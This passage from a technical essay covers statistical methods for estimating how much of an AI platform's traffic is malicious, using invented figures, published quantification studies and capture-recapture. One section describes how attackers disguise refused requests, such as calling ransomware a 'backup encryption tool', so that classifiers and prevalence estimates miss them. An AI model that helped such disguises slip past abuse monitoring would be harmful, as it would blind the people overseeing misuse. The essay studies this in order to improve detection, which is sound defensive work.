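| 2 | 33.0% | 0.0246% | 11,855 + 2,454 = 14,309 | 0.143% |

The third round gives 0.160%, the tenth gives 0.198%, and the estimate settles at 0.2%, the true figure under label shift. With only a yes-or-no flag, adjusted classify and count gives the same answer. The iteration is more useful with detailed scores, because a score far above the threshold then counts as stronger evidence than one just above it.

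In *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2021) analyzes the prevalence that makes the observed traffic most likely, which is the value the iteration is meant to find. This value is unique as long as the traffic includes at least one item that is more likely in one class than in the other. It can be exactly zero, as it is for the platform's classifier whenever the flag rate is 0.2% or lower. At those rates, adjusted classify and count would give zero or a negative number.

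Tasche also shows that a better classifier reduces the uncertainty of the estimate, even when only the prevalence matters and not the individual labels. In one numerical example, a prevalence of 20% is estimated from 100 unlabeled items. The standard error is about 10 percentage points if the classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one 76% of the time, and 4.6 points if it does so 98% of the time. Labeling all 100 items perfectly would give a standard error of 4 points. These figures assume unlimited training data, so a real estimate would be less certain.

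*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) provides theoretical support for earlier findings that maximum likelihood, the principle behind SLD, is robust. But SLD needs calibrated probabilities to start from, and it cannot detect a change in what malicious requests look like.

### Matching score distributions

Another method for label shift compares the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the platform splits its flagged conversations into two bands. The percentages below come from March's labels, and the last two columns show how many of June's conversations should be in each band if prevalence is 0.1% or 0.2%:

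| Score band | Share of malicious | Share of benign | Expected at 0.1% | Expected at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.02% | 6,998 | 11,996 |
| High | 30% | 0.18% | 20,982 | 23,964 |
| Not flagged | 20% | 99.80% | 9,972,020 | 9,964,040 |

HDy, a method from González-Castro and colleagues, tries many possible prevalences. For each one, it mixes the malicious and benign columns in that proportion and measures how far the mixture is from the observed scores. Its measure is the Hellinger distance. If o_b is the observed share in band b and m_b the share in the mixture:

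distance = √(1 − Σ √(o_b m_b))

The distance is zero when the two distributions match. The estimate is the prevalence that gives the smallest distance. If June has 11,996 very high scores and 23,964 high ones, the estimate is 0.2%.

Comparing the bands can also reveal a problem with the estimate. Suppose June has the same 35,960 flags, but all the extra ones are in the high band, so that there are 6,998 very high scores and 28,962 high ones. The very high band then implies a prevalence of 0.1%, while the high band implies 0.37%. HDy would return an estimate between the two, but no mixture of March's two columns fits June's counts. It is more likely that benign conversations have changed, perhaps because more people are asking innocent questions about security.

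The choice of bands affects the accuracy of the estimate. DyS, a later version of HDy, allows other distance measures but also commonly uses bands of equal width. Igiraneza and colleagues pushed a classifier's scores upward without changing their order. With equal-width bands, the errors of HDy and DyS grew, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often. The team's own method was unaffected when each band held the same number of labeled examples.

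### Ratio estimators

Vaz and colleagues use a single number instead of the whole distribution. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, take any function g that gives each item a number, such as a flag or a probability, and compare averages:

estimated prevalence = (average g in June − average g among March's benign items) / (average g among March's malicious items − average g among March's benign items)

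This method is called adjusted classify and count when g is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 for any other, and *probabilistic adjusted classify and count* when g is a probability. Both versions work under a weak form of label shift, in which only the distribution of g within each class has to stay the same. Attackers can therefore change their vocabulary without biasing the estimate, provided their scores stay the same.

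Vaz and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimator is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a confidence interval. With far more unlabeled items than labeled ones:

variance ≈ [(1 − π)²σ₀²/n₀ + π²σ₁²/n₁] / (μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of g among benign items, n₀ is the number of labeled benign items, and μ₁, σ₁² and n₁ are the corresponding quantities for malicious items. When π is tiny, almost all the error comes from the benign items. A good g for the platform therefore varies little among benign conversations, even if it misses many malicious ones. With 10,000 benign labels, counting all flags gives a standard error of 56% of the true prevalence. Counting only very high scores reduces this to 28%, although it lowers the detection rate from 80% to 50%.

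In tests on five datasets, with 300 labeled examples and prevalences of 10% to 50%, the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in all but one setting, where they did so 94% of the time. Probabilities worked better than yes-or-no labels in nearly every case.

Vaz and colleagues also offer a test of the assumption. The test finds the mixture of March's two score distributions that comes closest to June's scores, then uses simulations to check whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would explain. It would probably catch the extra high scores in the example above, but it can pass when the assumption is false. In their counterexample, the new benign items have exactly the same scores as malicious ones, so a mixture that is 100% malicious fits perfectly.

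### How the methods compare under different shifts

González and colleagues tested six methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer as negative, trained each method on 5,000 reviews, and asked it for the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They created label shift by changing that share, and covariate shift by changing the mix of books and electronics. Average errors in three of their settings, in percentage points, were:

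| Method | Label shift: prevalence changes by 50 points | Covariate shift: trained on electronics, tested on books, prevalence 50% in both | Both: 50 points more books, prevalence rises from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 8.9 | 14.7 | 3.8 |
| Averaged probabilities | 16.0 | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| Ratio estimator with probabilities | 3.6 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
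| DyS (score matching) | 3.0 | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| SLD | 2.4 | 20.0 | 3.1 |

SLD was the best method in the first column but the worst in the second, where it treated the unfamiliar book reviews as a change in prevalence. Averaging probabilities gave the smallest error in the second column and the second-largest in the first. When both the mix and the prevalence changed, the methods built for label shift usually did better. But when the reviews switched completely from electronics to books and prevalence rose to 75%, every method was off by at least 18 points.

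González and colleagues also tested local covariate shift, in which only one type of positive item becomes more common. AI companies probably face this often. Suppose the platform's classifier catches 90% of fraud requests and 60% of malware requests, and two-thirds of March's malicious conversations are fraud, which gives the overall 80%. If June has 10,000 more malicious conversations and all of them ask for malware, adjusted classify and count will estimate about 17,500 instead of 20,000. In González and colleagues' test, the methods that adjust for label shift got worse, while the unadjusted ones improved only because two of their errors partly canceled. A company can avoid the problem by estimating fraud and malware separately, if its labels distinguish them.

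In a last test, González and colleagues changed the number of stars that counted as positive. This is *concept shift*, where the meaning of the label changes, as it would if the platform rewrote its policy between March and June. All six methods failed, and they argue that no method can adapt to arbitrary changes of this kind without outside information.

Even with no shift, SLD's average error in the label-shift experiment was 1.4 percentage points, which is 14 times the platform's prevalence of 0.1%. A sample of 500 of the platform's conversations would usually contain no malicious ones. The comparison is therefore useful for learning which assumption suits which change, but it doesn't show how accurate any of these methods would be at such a low prevalence.

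Later studies mostly agree about the assumptions. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) again found that averaging probabilities worked best of the standard methods under covariate shift, ahead of SLD and the ratio estimator. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) studied items linked in networks and found that label shift was generally easier to handle than covariate shift. Giving more weight to labeled items close to the new ones in the network usually improved estimates under covariate shift but usually worsened them under label shift.

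Igiraneza and colleagues compared their method with 11 others under label shift. Their method usually had the narrowest intervals and SLD the second narrowest, but SLD's estimates were closer to the truth on several real datasets.

SLD also won the LeQua 2022 competition, but that result is little evidence of how well it handles other kinds of change. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) explains that the organizers drew 5,000 test samples for each task, with every possible prevalence equally likely. In the yes-or-no tasks, only about one sample in a hundred would have a prevalence below 1%. A competition like this rewards methods that handle large label shifts, but an AI company needs to detect a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2%.

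### Calibrate-Extrapolate

Wu and Resnick divide the procedure into two phases. In the calibration phase, the analyst labels a sample from a base dataset, such as March's traffic, and fits a *calibration curve*, which gives the probability that an item with a given score is positive. The analyst can label extra items with rare scores, or use Neyman allocation, without biasing the curve. The analyst then applies the curve to every score in the base dataset to get the dataset's prevalence. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst estimates the prevalence of new traffic by assuming that some property of the base dataset also holds for the new traffic.

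One simulation used 20,000 items, of which 20% were positive, and labeled up to 200 from each of ten score bands. Adding up the classifier's raw scores as if they were probabilities gave an estimated prevalence of 39.7%. After calibration, the estimate was 20.4%, with a 95% interval of 19.9% to 20.9%. A much weaker classifier gave 19.7% after calibration, with a wider interval of 18.3% to 21.2%. Calibration therefore works even with a poor classifier, as long as the labels come from the traffic being measured.

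The choice of assumption matters in the second phase. The analyst can assume that the calibration curve is stable, and average the calibrated probabilities, or assume that each class keeps its own distribution of scores (a stable class density), and look for the best mixture. Wu and Resnick tried both on simulated data for which they knew which assumption was true:

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | Base prevalence | New prevalence | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable densities |
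|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class densities | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Class densities | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Assuming a stable curve makes the estimate understate changes in prevalence. In the second row, prevalence tripled but the estimate barely rose, because the weak classifier's curve assigns fairly similar probabilities to low and high scores. The estimate overstates changes if we assume stable densities instead. In the last row, prevalence rose by two percentage points, but the estimate reached 98%. The weak classifier's scores had changed a lot, and if each class's score density is unchanged, only an enormous change in prevalence can explain that.

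The same thing happens on the invented platform. When flags rise by 29%, from 27,980 to 35,960, assuming a stable curve gives a 23% increase in malicious conversations, while assuming stable densities gives a 100% increase. If flags instead fall to 20,000, the estimate is about 7,700 malicious conversations with a stable curve and zero with stable densities. With a stable curve, the estimated prevalence always stays between 0.02% and 28.6%, however the traffic changes, because those are the lowest and highest probabilities on the curve.

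A company that doesn't know which assumption is right should calculate both estimates and report the range. When Wu and Resnick estimated the prevalence of toxic comments on news stories during 2022, using labels from August 2021, the two assumptions gave a range of estimates for each site and week. YouTube's estimates were consistently higher than Twitter's, and Twitter's were higher than Reddit's, so the ranking of the sites was more reliable than the estimated levels. A stronger classifier narrows the range. In the simulations, the wrong assumption caused an error of 3 to 7 points with the strong classifier and 36 to 65 points with the weak one.

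### Multicalibration

The calibration curve can change under covariate shift. Two kinds of conversation can have the same score but different chances of being malicious, so if one kind becomes more common, the curve changes even though the chances within each kind don't. Xu and colleagues describe this problem at Pinterest, where the share of AI-generated images among items with the same score can differ between art and home decor. Pooling all the labels worked well for comparing countries, but they warn against it for comparing subjects such as these.

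Suppose 10,000 of the platform's 27,980 flags in March were for conversations about the kind of server flaw in the news, and 10% of those conversations were malicious. Of the other 17,980, 39% were malicious. In June, the first group triples to 30,000 and nothing else changes. The classifier now flags 47,980 conversations, of which 10,000 are malicious, and misses about 2,000 more.

| Method | Estimated malicious total |
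|---|---|
| Truth | about 12,000 |
| Label-shift correction | about 35,000 |
| One calibration curve for all traffic | about 15,700 |
| Separate calibration for the two groups | about 12,000 |

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, generalizes the last row. It requires the probabilities to be right at every score within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) expresses this as a condition on the average error. For every score s and every group:

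average of (Y − s), among items in the group with score s, ≈ 0

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased prevalence estimate under covariate shift. The reason is easiest to see by writing w(X) for how much more common a kind of conversation is in June than it was in March. For the server questions, w is 3. Under covariate shift:

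error of the June estimate = March average of w(X) × (s(X) − Y)

Ordinary calibration makes the average error, s − Y, zero at each score, but doesn't guarantee this once some conversations count three times as much as others. Multicalibration makes the average error zero for each combination of group and score. If the weight w is the same for all conversations within each combination, the weighted total error is also zero, and the company doesn't need to know w in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a related result about how multicalibration carries over to a new population, and cites earlier work in which multicalibration did at least as well as methods that estimate w directly.

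In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, standard methods became more biased as the shift grew, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states from census survey data and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. Each kind of conversation has to keep the same chance of being malicious, so multicalibration does not solve label shift. The groups also have to capture how the traffic changes. If the platform calibrated separately by country but not by subject, its estimate for the server questions could still be wrong. Linder and colleagues stress that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the new population may differ. For example, labels from March can't be used to estimate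 how often a kind of request that first appeared in June is malicious.

Multicalibration is also a weaker guarantee for small groups. The definition in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* allows each group a squared error inversely proportional to its size. The 10,000 flagged server questions are 0.1% of March's traffic, so the squared error allowed for them is 1,000 times that allowed for the traffic as a whole. To keep the error in small groups lower than this, the platform needs enough labels in every group that matters, and the groups that matter most for misuse may be the smallest.

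### Attackers who change their appearance

Natural changes in traffic may roughly follow one of these assumptions, but attackers have a reason to break both. A person whose request for ransomware is refused can ask for a "backup encryption tool" instead. Malicious conversations then no longer look as they did in March, so the detection rate falls and label shift doesn't hold. Covariate shift doesn't hold either, because text that was almost always benign in March is sometimes malicious in June.

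Suppose that June has the same 10,000 malicious conversations as March, plus another 10,000 disguised so that the classifier misses 99% of them. Prevalence has doubled to 0.2%.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious and flagged | 8,000 | 8,100 |
| Benign and flagged | 19,980 | 19,960 |
| All flags | 27,980 | 28,060 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 40.5% |
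| Precision | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Estimate from averaged probabilities | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Estimate from adjusted classify and count or SLD | 0.100% | 0.101% |

The estimates barely move because the rise in prevalence and the fall in the detection rate almost cancel. If the detection rate was d in March and is d′ in June, and the false positive rate f hasn't changed, adjusted classify and count gives:

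estimated prevalence = true prevalence × (d′ − f) / (d − f)

More detailed scores might not help. If the disguised requests have the same scores as benign ones, a mixture of March's two distributions still fits June's scores, so HDy will find a good match and June's scores will pass the test from Vaz and colleagues. Reading the flagged conversations won't help either, since precision has hardly changed.

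If half of March's attackers adopt a disguise and no new attackers arrive, flags fall to 24,030 and the estimate falls to about 0.05%. The company would report that abuse had halved even though it had stayed the same.

New labels can correct the estimate if they come from a random sample that includes unflagged conversations. In the stratified plan for March, reviewers read about 9,180 unflagged conversations and expected to find two malicious ones. In June, a sample of the same size would contain about 11, which raises the estimated total to about 20,000, with a standard error of roughly 18%. The change is large enough to notice, since reviewers would find six or more misses about 96% of the time in June, compared with about 1% in a month like March. The new labels also give the company examples for retraining the classifier, though attackers can then change their disguise again.

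Regular sampling, such as the daily sampling at Pinterest that Dobi and colleagues describe, is therefore safer than repeatedly extrapolating from old labels. A smaller company might prefer to combine a few fresh labels with its old correction. Vaz and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. This works well under label shift, but the formula for the old correction's error doesn't account for disguises. If the platform combined 10,000 random labels from June with a flag correction based on 10,000 benign labels from March, the average result would be about 0.16% instead of 0.2%.

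The accuracy of fresh labels also depends on how many of the disguised conversations reviewers recognize. The estimate will be about 15,000 if they recognize half, but it will stay near 10,000 if they recognize none, however many conversations they read.

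## Inferring the attack share from aggregate patterns without labels

On a login page, reviewers can't recognize attacks, because a wrong password looks the same whether a customer mistyped it or a criminal guessed it. *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) offers a way to estimate what share of login requests are attacks without labeling any of them. Unlike the corrections for label shift, this method works even if attackers change their behavior every day, but it relies on legitimate users staying predictable.

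### Estimating attacks from login failures

The method is for attackers who try a few common passwords on each of millions of accounts, so that no single account has enough failures to trigger a lockout. It makes three assumptions:

- Attackers' successful logins are a tiny fraction of all successful logins. Even a good guesser succeeds only about once in 1,000 tries. If half of all requests were attacks and legitimate users succeeded 95% of the time, legitimate logins would still outnumber malicious ones by 950 to 1.
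- Legitimate users fail at the same rate whichever browser, network or group of accounts we look at.
- Other features of legitimate traffic, such as browser version, are independent of one another and change slowly if at all.

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 login requests in a day, of which 240,000 fail, and legitimate users fail 5% of the time. Nearly all of the 760,000 successes are legitimate, and legitimate users have 5 failures for every 95 successes, so they account for about 40,000 failures. The other 200,000 must be attacks, which is 20% of all requests. In general, if F is the number of failures, L the number of successes and p the legitimate failure rate:

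attack requests ≈ F − cL, where c = p/(1 − p)

ratio of bad to good requests ≈ (F − cL) / (L(1 + c))

The ratio here is 200,000 to 800,000, or 0.25. Adjusted classify and count gives the same attack share if we treat a failed login as a flag, with a detection rate of about 100% and a false positive rate of 5%: (0.24 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.20. The new part is how the 5% false positive rate is estimated.

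Attacks can raise the ratio of failures to successes but can't lower it. The site can therefore divide its traffic into large groups and use the lowest ratio as its estimate of c. If at least one group is free of attacks, the estimate is right apart from sampling error. An attack-free group is plausible because attackers rarely have a complete list of accounts and control only some network addresses.

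Herley and Schechter suggest sorting accounts into groups by their failure ratio on one day, then measuring each group's ratio on later days. If the site used the same day for both, the lowest group's ratio would be low partly by chance. With 14 million logins a day and 20 groups, each group would have about 700,000 requests, enough to estimate p to within about 1% of its value. A ratio that stays constant for weeks suggests that a group is clean, as does agreement between groups based on accounts, browsers and networks. Neither proves it, because a steady attack spread evenly across the groups would produce the same patterns.

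The clean group also shows how often each feature occurs in legitimate traffic. For any other group, the site subtracts the legitimate part from what it observes and attributes the rest to attackers. If π is the attack share and x is a feature:

share of attacks with x = [share of all requests with x − (1 − π) × share of legitimate requests with x] / π

The odds that a request with feature x is malicious equal the ratio of bad to good requests multiplied by how much more common x is among attacks than among legitimate requests. Herley and Schechter illustrate this with made-up numbers. A quarter of all requests are attacks, and the attacker knows only 80% of the accounts, so two of ten equal groups of accounts receive no attacks and the other eight have a bad-to-good ratio of 0.42. Failed attempts with one of the 100 most common passwords are 194 times as common among attacks as among legitimate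 requests. In the eight attacked groups, such a failure is therefore about 81 times as likely to be malicious as legitimate. In the other two groups, the odds are zero for the same kind of request.

### How errors in the baseline affect the estimate

The 2019 paper has no real traffic data, only the illustration and a sensitivity analysis. In the analysis, the true legitimate failure rate is 7%, but the site estimates it at 7.32% or, in a worse case, 8.26%. Putting these rates into the paper's formula gives the following estimates:

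| True attack share | Estimate with a baseline of 7.32% | Estimate with a baseline of 8.26% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.7% | below zero |
| 0.1% | below zero | below zero |

Herley and Schechter call the estimate extremely accurate, even with the worse baseline, once attacks make up about 10% or more of traffic. That slightly overstates the accuracy at 10%, where the estimate is 12% too low, but it's fair for larger attack shares. They are also right that overestimating the baseline makes the method err toward calling traffic benign.

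The bottom rows are the ones that matter for rare abuse. A baseline of 8.26% would result if the least-attacked group were still 1.4% attacks. If π₀ is the attack share in that group:

estimated share = (π − π₀) / (1 − π₀)

In effect, the method measures how much more often logins fail across all traffic than in its cleanest part. To measure a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, a site would need to know the legitimate failure rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. That takes about seven million requests from one clean group. Legitimate users would also have to fail at the same rate everywhere to within that margin, which more data can't guarantee. Herley and Schechter cite estimates that typos cause 4.5% of login attempts to fail overall and 9% on touchscreens. They recommend treating phones separately. Otherwise, one extra percentage point of phone traffic would shift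 the failure rate by more than twice the allowed error.

### Evidence from real traffic

*Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) used a different method to search 34 million login requests to two universities and found 29 clusters of attack traffic, including some that used hundreds of network addresses or deliberately sent few requests a day. An earlier study of the same logs had found only three attacks. An analyst who removed those three and treated the rest as clean would therefore have had a contaminated baseline. The contamination was probably small, since Islam and colleagues say the missed attacks don't appear to have affected the earlier study's findings about ordinary users.

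Their results also give some support to the first assumption. The attacks they found compromised hundreds of accounts, very few compared with millions of legitimate logins. This is reassuring because many of the attackers were trying usernames and passwords stolen from other sites, and Herley and Schechter don't claim that the assumption holds for that kind of attack.

*Automated Detection of Automated Traffic* (Herley, 2022) tested a related method on 3 million web requests and 5.1 million Twitter accounts. On the Twitter data, the method performed about as well as Botometer, an existing bot-detection tool. This is good evidence that clean groups can help find automated traffic, but performing about as well as another tool at identifying bots doesn't show that the estimated total is right.

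A Microsoft patent application, *Method And Apparatus To Detect Scripted Network Traffic* (Herley, Tu and colleagues, 2021), describes how software could find the clean groups automatically. The software compares the distribution of a feature across groups, selects groups whose distributions nearly match, and uses the median as the clean distribution. This makes sense if legitimate users are similar across groups and attacks distort each group differently. An attacker who spreads requests evenly would defeat it, because the contaminated groups would match too.

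### Estimating prevalence from confirmed malicious examples

An AI company usually has a collection of confirmed malicious conversations and a huge amount of unlabeled traffic, but no group of conversations that it knows to be clean. Machine learning researchers call this *positive and unlabeled* data, and they call estimating the share of positives *class-prior estimation* or *mixture proportion estimation*.

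The data alone can't determine the attack share, even with unlimited traffic. Suppose the confirmed examples include requests for ransomware, and the company finds 9,000 similar requests in its logs. All 9,000 could be malicious, or some could come from novelists and security testers who write the same things. Both explanations fit the logs equally well, because the company has no separate sample of benign conversations. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that few confirmed cases could mean that the class is rare or that few of its members have been confirmed.

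The data do determine the largest possible share. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, estimate it with a classifier that scores how much each item resembles the confirmed examples. For every score threshold, they compare the share of all traffic above it with the share of confirmed examples above it:

upper bound on prevalence = share of all traffic above the threshold / share of confirmed examples above the threshold

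If the confirmed examples are representative, this estimate exceeds the true prevalence, π, by (1 − π) × (share of benign items above the threshold) / (share of malicious items above the threshold). The excess is zero at a threshold with malicious items but no benign items above it. Garg and colleagues call the group of items above such a threshold a *pure positive bin*.

Here are the bounds for the invented platform, using its flags, the very high score band from the previous section, and an imaginary band that contains no benign conversations:

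| Region | Share of malicious | Share of benign | Share of all traffic | Upper bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 80% | 0.2% | 0.280% | 0.35% |
| Very high scores | 50% | 0.02% | 0.070% | 0.14% |
| Purely malicious band | 5% | 0% | 0.005% | 0.10% |

The bound equals the true prevalence divided by the region's precision. All flags together have a precision of 29%, so the bound is 3.5 times the true prevalence. A small region can give a tight bound if it's pure, but a very small one contains too few confirmed examples for a stable estimate. Garg and colleagues therefore choose the threshold with the lowest upper confidence limit, which balances purity against sampling error.

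Bekker and Davis list four conditions that would make the prevalence identifiable, from strongest to weakest:

1. Malicious and benign items don't overlap at all.
2. Some region defined by particular attributes is purely malicious.
3. Some region defined by any function, such as a classifier score, is purely malicious.
4. The benign distribution isn't itself a mixture that contains the malicious distribution. Researchers call this *irreducibility*.

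The fourth condition is enough in theory, but *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that it's hard to check. To check it, the company would have to know what benign traffic looks like, and it doesn't. Garg and colleagues add that under this condition alone, an estimate can approach the truth arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

Dual-use requests can violate these conditions. If the platform's 3,000 malicious and 60,000 benign dual-use conversations have identical wording, no region separates them, and the upper bound for malicious dual-use conversations is 63,000, or 21 times the true number. The bound is much more useful for plainly prohibited requests, where it is 9,000 and the true number is 7,000.

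The login method reverses this one by starting with known legitimate traffic, so it gives an upper bound on the legitimate share and hence a lower bound on the attack share. It needs a region that is almost purely benign, and successful logins provide one. Legitimate users succeed 95% of the time and 76% of all requests succeed, so at most 76/95, or 80%, of requests are legitimate and at least 20% are attacks.

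If the invented platform had representative samples of both classes, it could calculate both bounds. Unflagged conversations are 99.72% of its traffic and 99.8% of its benign traffic, so at least 0.08% of conversations are malicious. The flagged conversations give an upper bound of 0.35%. But the lower bound needs an accurate false positive rate, and with good samples of both classes, the platform could use the corrections for label shift instead.

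### Why chatbot requests are a poor fit

The closest equivalent to a failed login in chatbot traffic is probably a refusal, but a refusal is the model's own judgment of the request. Someone who guesses passwords can't avoid failing most of the time, whereas someone who disguises a request for malware can get an answer and look like any other satisfied user. Refusal rates also differ between groups of legitimate users, as false positive rates do, so the group with the lowest refusal rate might be a poor baseline for the others.

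Legitimate use is also much less stable than typing mistakes. Suppose 1% of the platform's benign conversations have some feature that is common in attacks, such as a question about security software, and a new coding product raises this to 1.1%. The increase of about 10,000 conversations would match the platform's entire malicious total, and a method that assumes stable benign traffic would count them as abuse. To re-estimate the baseline after each release, the company would need a group that used the new product and contained almost no abuse.

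Methods based on confirmed examples have a different weakness, which is that confirmed cases are not a random sample of malicious requests. The simplest methods assume what Bekker and Davis call *selected completely at random*, meaning that every positive (here, malicious) item has the same chance of being confirmed. Bekker and Davis also describe a more realistic pattern, in which positive items that resemble negative ones are less likely to be confirmed.

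Suppose that all of the platform's confirmed examples come from the 8,000 flagged malicious conversations. The purely malicious band has 500 conversations, which is 6.25% of those 8,000, so the estimate is 0.005%/6.25%, or 0.08%. This estimate was meant to be an upper bound, but it is below the true prevalence because no confirmed example resembles the 2,000 malicious conversations that the classifier missed. The problem remains even if the band is perfectly pure, because the company could check the band's purity by reading its conversations but couldn't learn from them what share of all malicious conversations the band holds.

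Mistakes among the confirmed cases have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If a tenth of the confirmed examples were really benign and none of those fell in the pure band, the estimate from an otherwise representative collection would rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) covers this case. Its method again needs an extra condition to give a unique answer, and uses the one that makes the two classes as different as possible. This is a reasonable statistical convention, but it may suit this problem poorly because people who disguise their requests are trying to make them look benign.

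### Narrower problems that fit better

Aggregate methods are more promising for automated abuse, where scripts can make up a large share of some group's traffic and have trouble imitating people in every respect. Herley (2023), in *Approximating Naive Bayes on Unlabelled Categorical Data*, needs only some attribute that is K times as common among legitimate users as among bots, for any K above 1. If at least one group has no bots, dividing the attribute's frequency elsewhere by its frequency in the clean group gives a lower bound:

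1 − (frequency in this group / frequency in the clean group) = π × (1 − 1/K)

If K is 10, the estimate is 90% of the true share, and if K is 2, it's half. The estimate is a valid lower bound even if the site doesn't know K, as long as legitimate users are the same in both groups.

Herley gives account registration as one example. Legitimate users might sign up with university email addresses much more often than bots, which tend to use free anonymous ones. If 4% of sign-ups in a clean group use university addresses but only 3% in another group do, at least 25% of the second group are bots. An AI company could use this method to estimate how many fake accounts it has, but it would have to compare sign-ups from the same weeks, since students probably sign up in waves when term starts.

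The method also seems well suited to bulk extraction, in which someone sends huge numbers of automated prompts to collect a model's replies. Suppose that 60% of legitimate conversations in a consumer app include a follow-up question, compared with 6% of scripted ones. If scripts produce 20% of the conversations from new accounts, 49.2% of those conversations will include a follow-up, and the estimated scripted share will be 18%. The method would work less well on an API, where legitimate customers also send automated requests. It would also stop working if the scripts began asking follow-up questions, because K would fall toward 1 and the estimate toward zero. A company should therefore use several attributes and prefer ones that are hard to fake.

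Network addresses are harder to fake than text. *Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on the IP Size Distribution* describes a system that found fraudulent automated traffic in 90 days of Google data by looking for unusual patterns in how many users share each address. The system used only aggregate statistics, not profiles of individual users, which would considerably help a company whose privacy terms stop it from reading conversations.

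Decoys can provide examples of automated abuse that don't depend on the company's own classifier. *Good Bot, Bad Bot* studied websites that had no real users. An average site received 37,753 requests a month, of which 57% were clearly malicious. That share doesn't carry over to real sites, because a decoy has no ordinary visitors. An AI company could still set up an unadvertised sign-up page to learn how registration bots behave, although the page would attract mostly indiscriminate bots and few of the people who target the company's models specifically.

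## Estimating the total from overlapping detections

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist can catch some, tag and release them, then catch more later. If a fifth of the later catch have tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives this as the standard use of *capture-recapture*, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between incomplete samples. The calculation goes back to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

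Researchers also use the method to count people who are hard to find. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) gives the example of people who inject drugs in a city. To plan programs against hepatitis C and HIV, health officials need to know how many of these people there are, but nobody has a complete list. A clinic and the police might each have a partial list, and the number of people on both gives some idea of how many are on neither.

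An AI company can also have partial lists of malicious conversations. Its classifier catches some, and its investigators find others by following tips or linked accounts.

### The Lincoln-Petersen estimator

Suppose the invented platform's reviewers have confirmed all 8,000 malicious conversations that the classifier flagged. Investigators who didn't use the flags found 1,000 malicious conversations in the same traffic, and the classifier had flagged 800 of them.

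| | Found by investigators | Not found by investigators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | unknown | unknown |
| All | 1,000 | unknown | unknown |

The classifier flagged 80% of what the investigators found. If it also flagged 80% of all malicious conversations, the malicious total is 8,000/0.8, or 10,000. In general, if the two lists have n₁ and n₂ entries and share m of them:

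malicious total ≈ n₁n₂/m

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimator*. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) derives it from the table's odds ratio. Among conversations the investigators found, the odds of a flag are 800 to 200. If the two searches are independent, the odds are the same among those they didn't find, so the odds ratio is 1. The number missed by both is then 7,200 × 200/800, or 1,800, which again makes the total 10,000.

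The formula breaks down when the lists share nothing, because it divides by zero. Chapman's correction from 1951 avoids this and reduces the bias when the overlap is small:

malicious total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

The corrected estimate for the platform is 9,998, with a standard error of about 150. But the correction can't make up for missing data. If the classifier had caught 20 conversations about biological weapons and the investigators had found four others, the corrected estimate would be 104. If one of the investigators' four had also been among the classifier's 20, the estimate would be about 52.

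### What the estimate assumes

The estimator relies on five assumptions:

- The population is closed, so both searches cover the same conversations.
- The company recognizes every match between the lists.
- Both lists contain only malicious conversations.
- The searches are independent, so a catch by one doesn't affect the chance of a catch by the other.
- Within each search, every malicious conversation has the same chance of being caught.

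Here is what happens to the platform's estimate when one of them fails:

| What happens | Classifier's list | Investigators' list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 8,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Half of the investigators' finds are from other months | 8,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 20,000 |
| The company overlooks a tenth of the matches | 8,000 | 1,000 | 720 | about 11,100 |
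| The classifier's list includes unverified flags | 27,980 | 1,000 | 800 | about 35,000 |
| Both searches favor obvious cases | 8,000 | 1,000 | 950 | about 8,400 |

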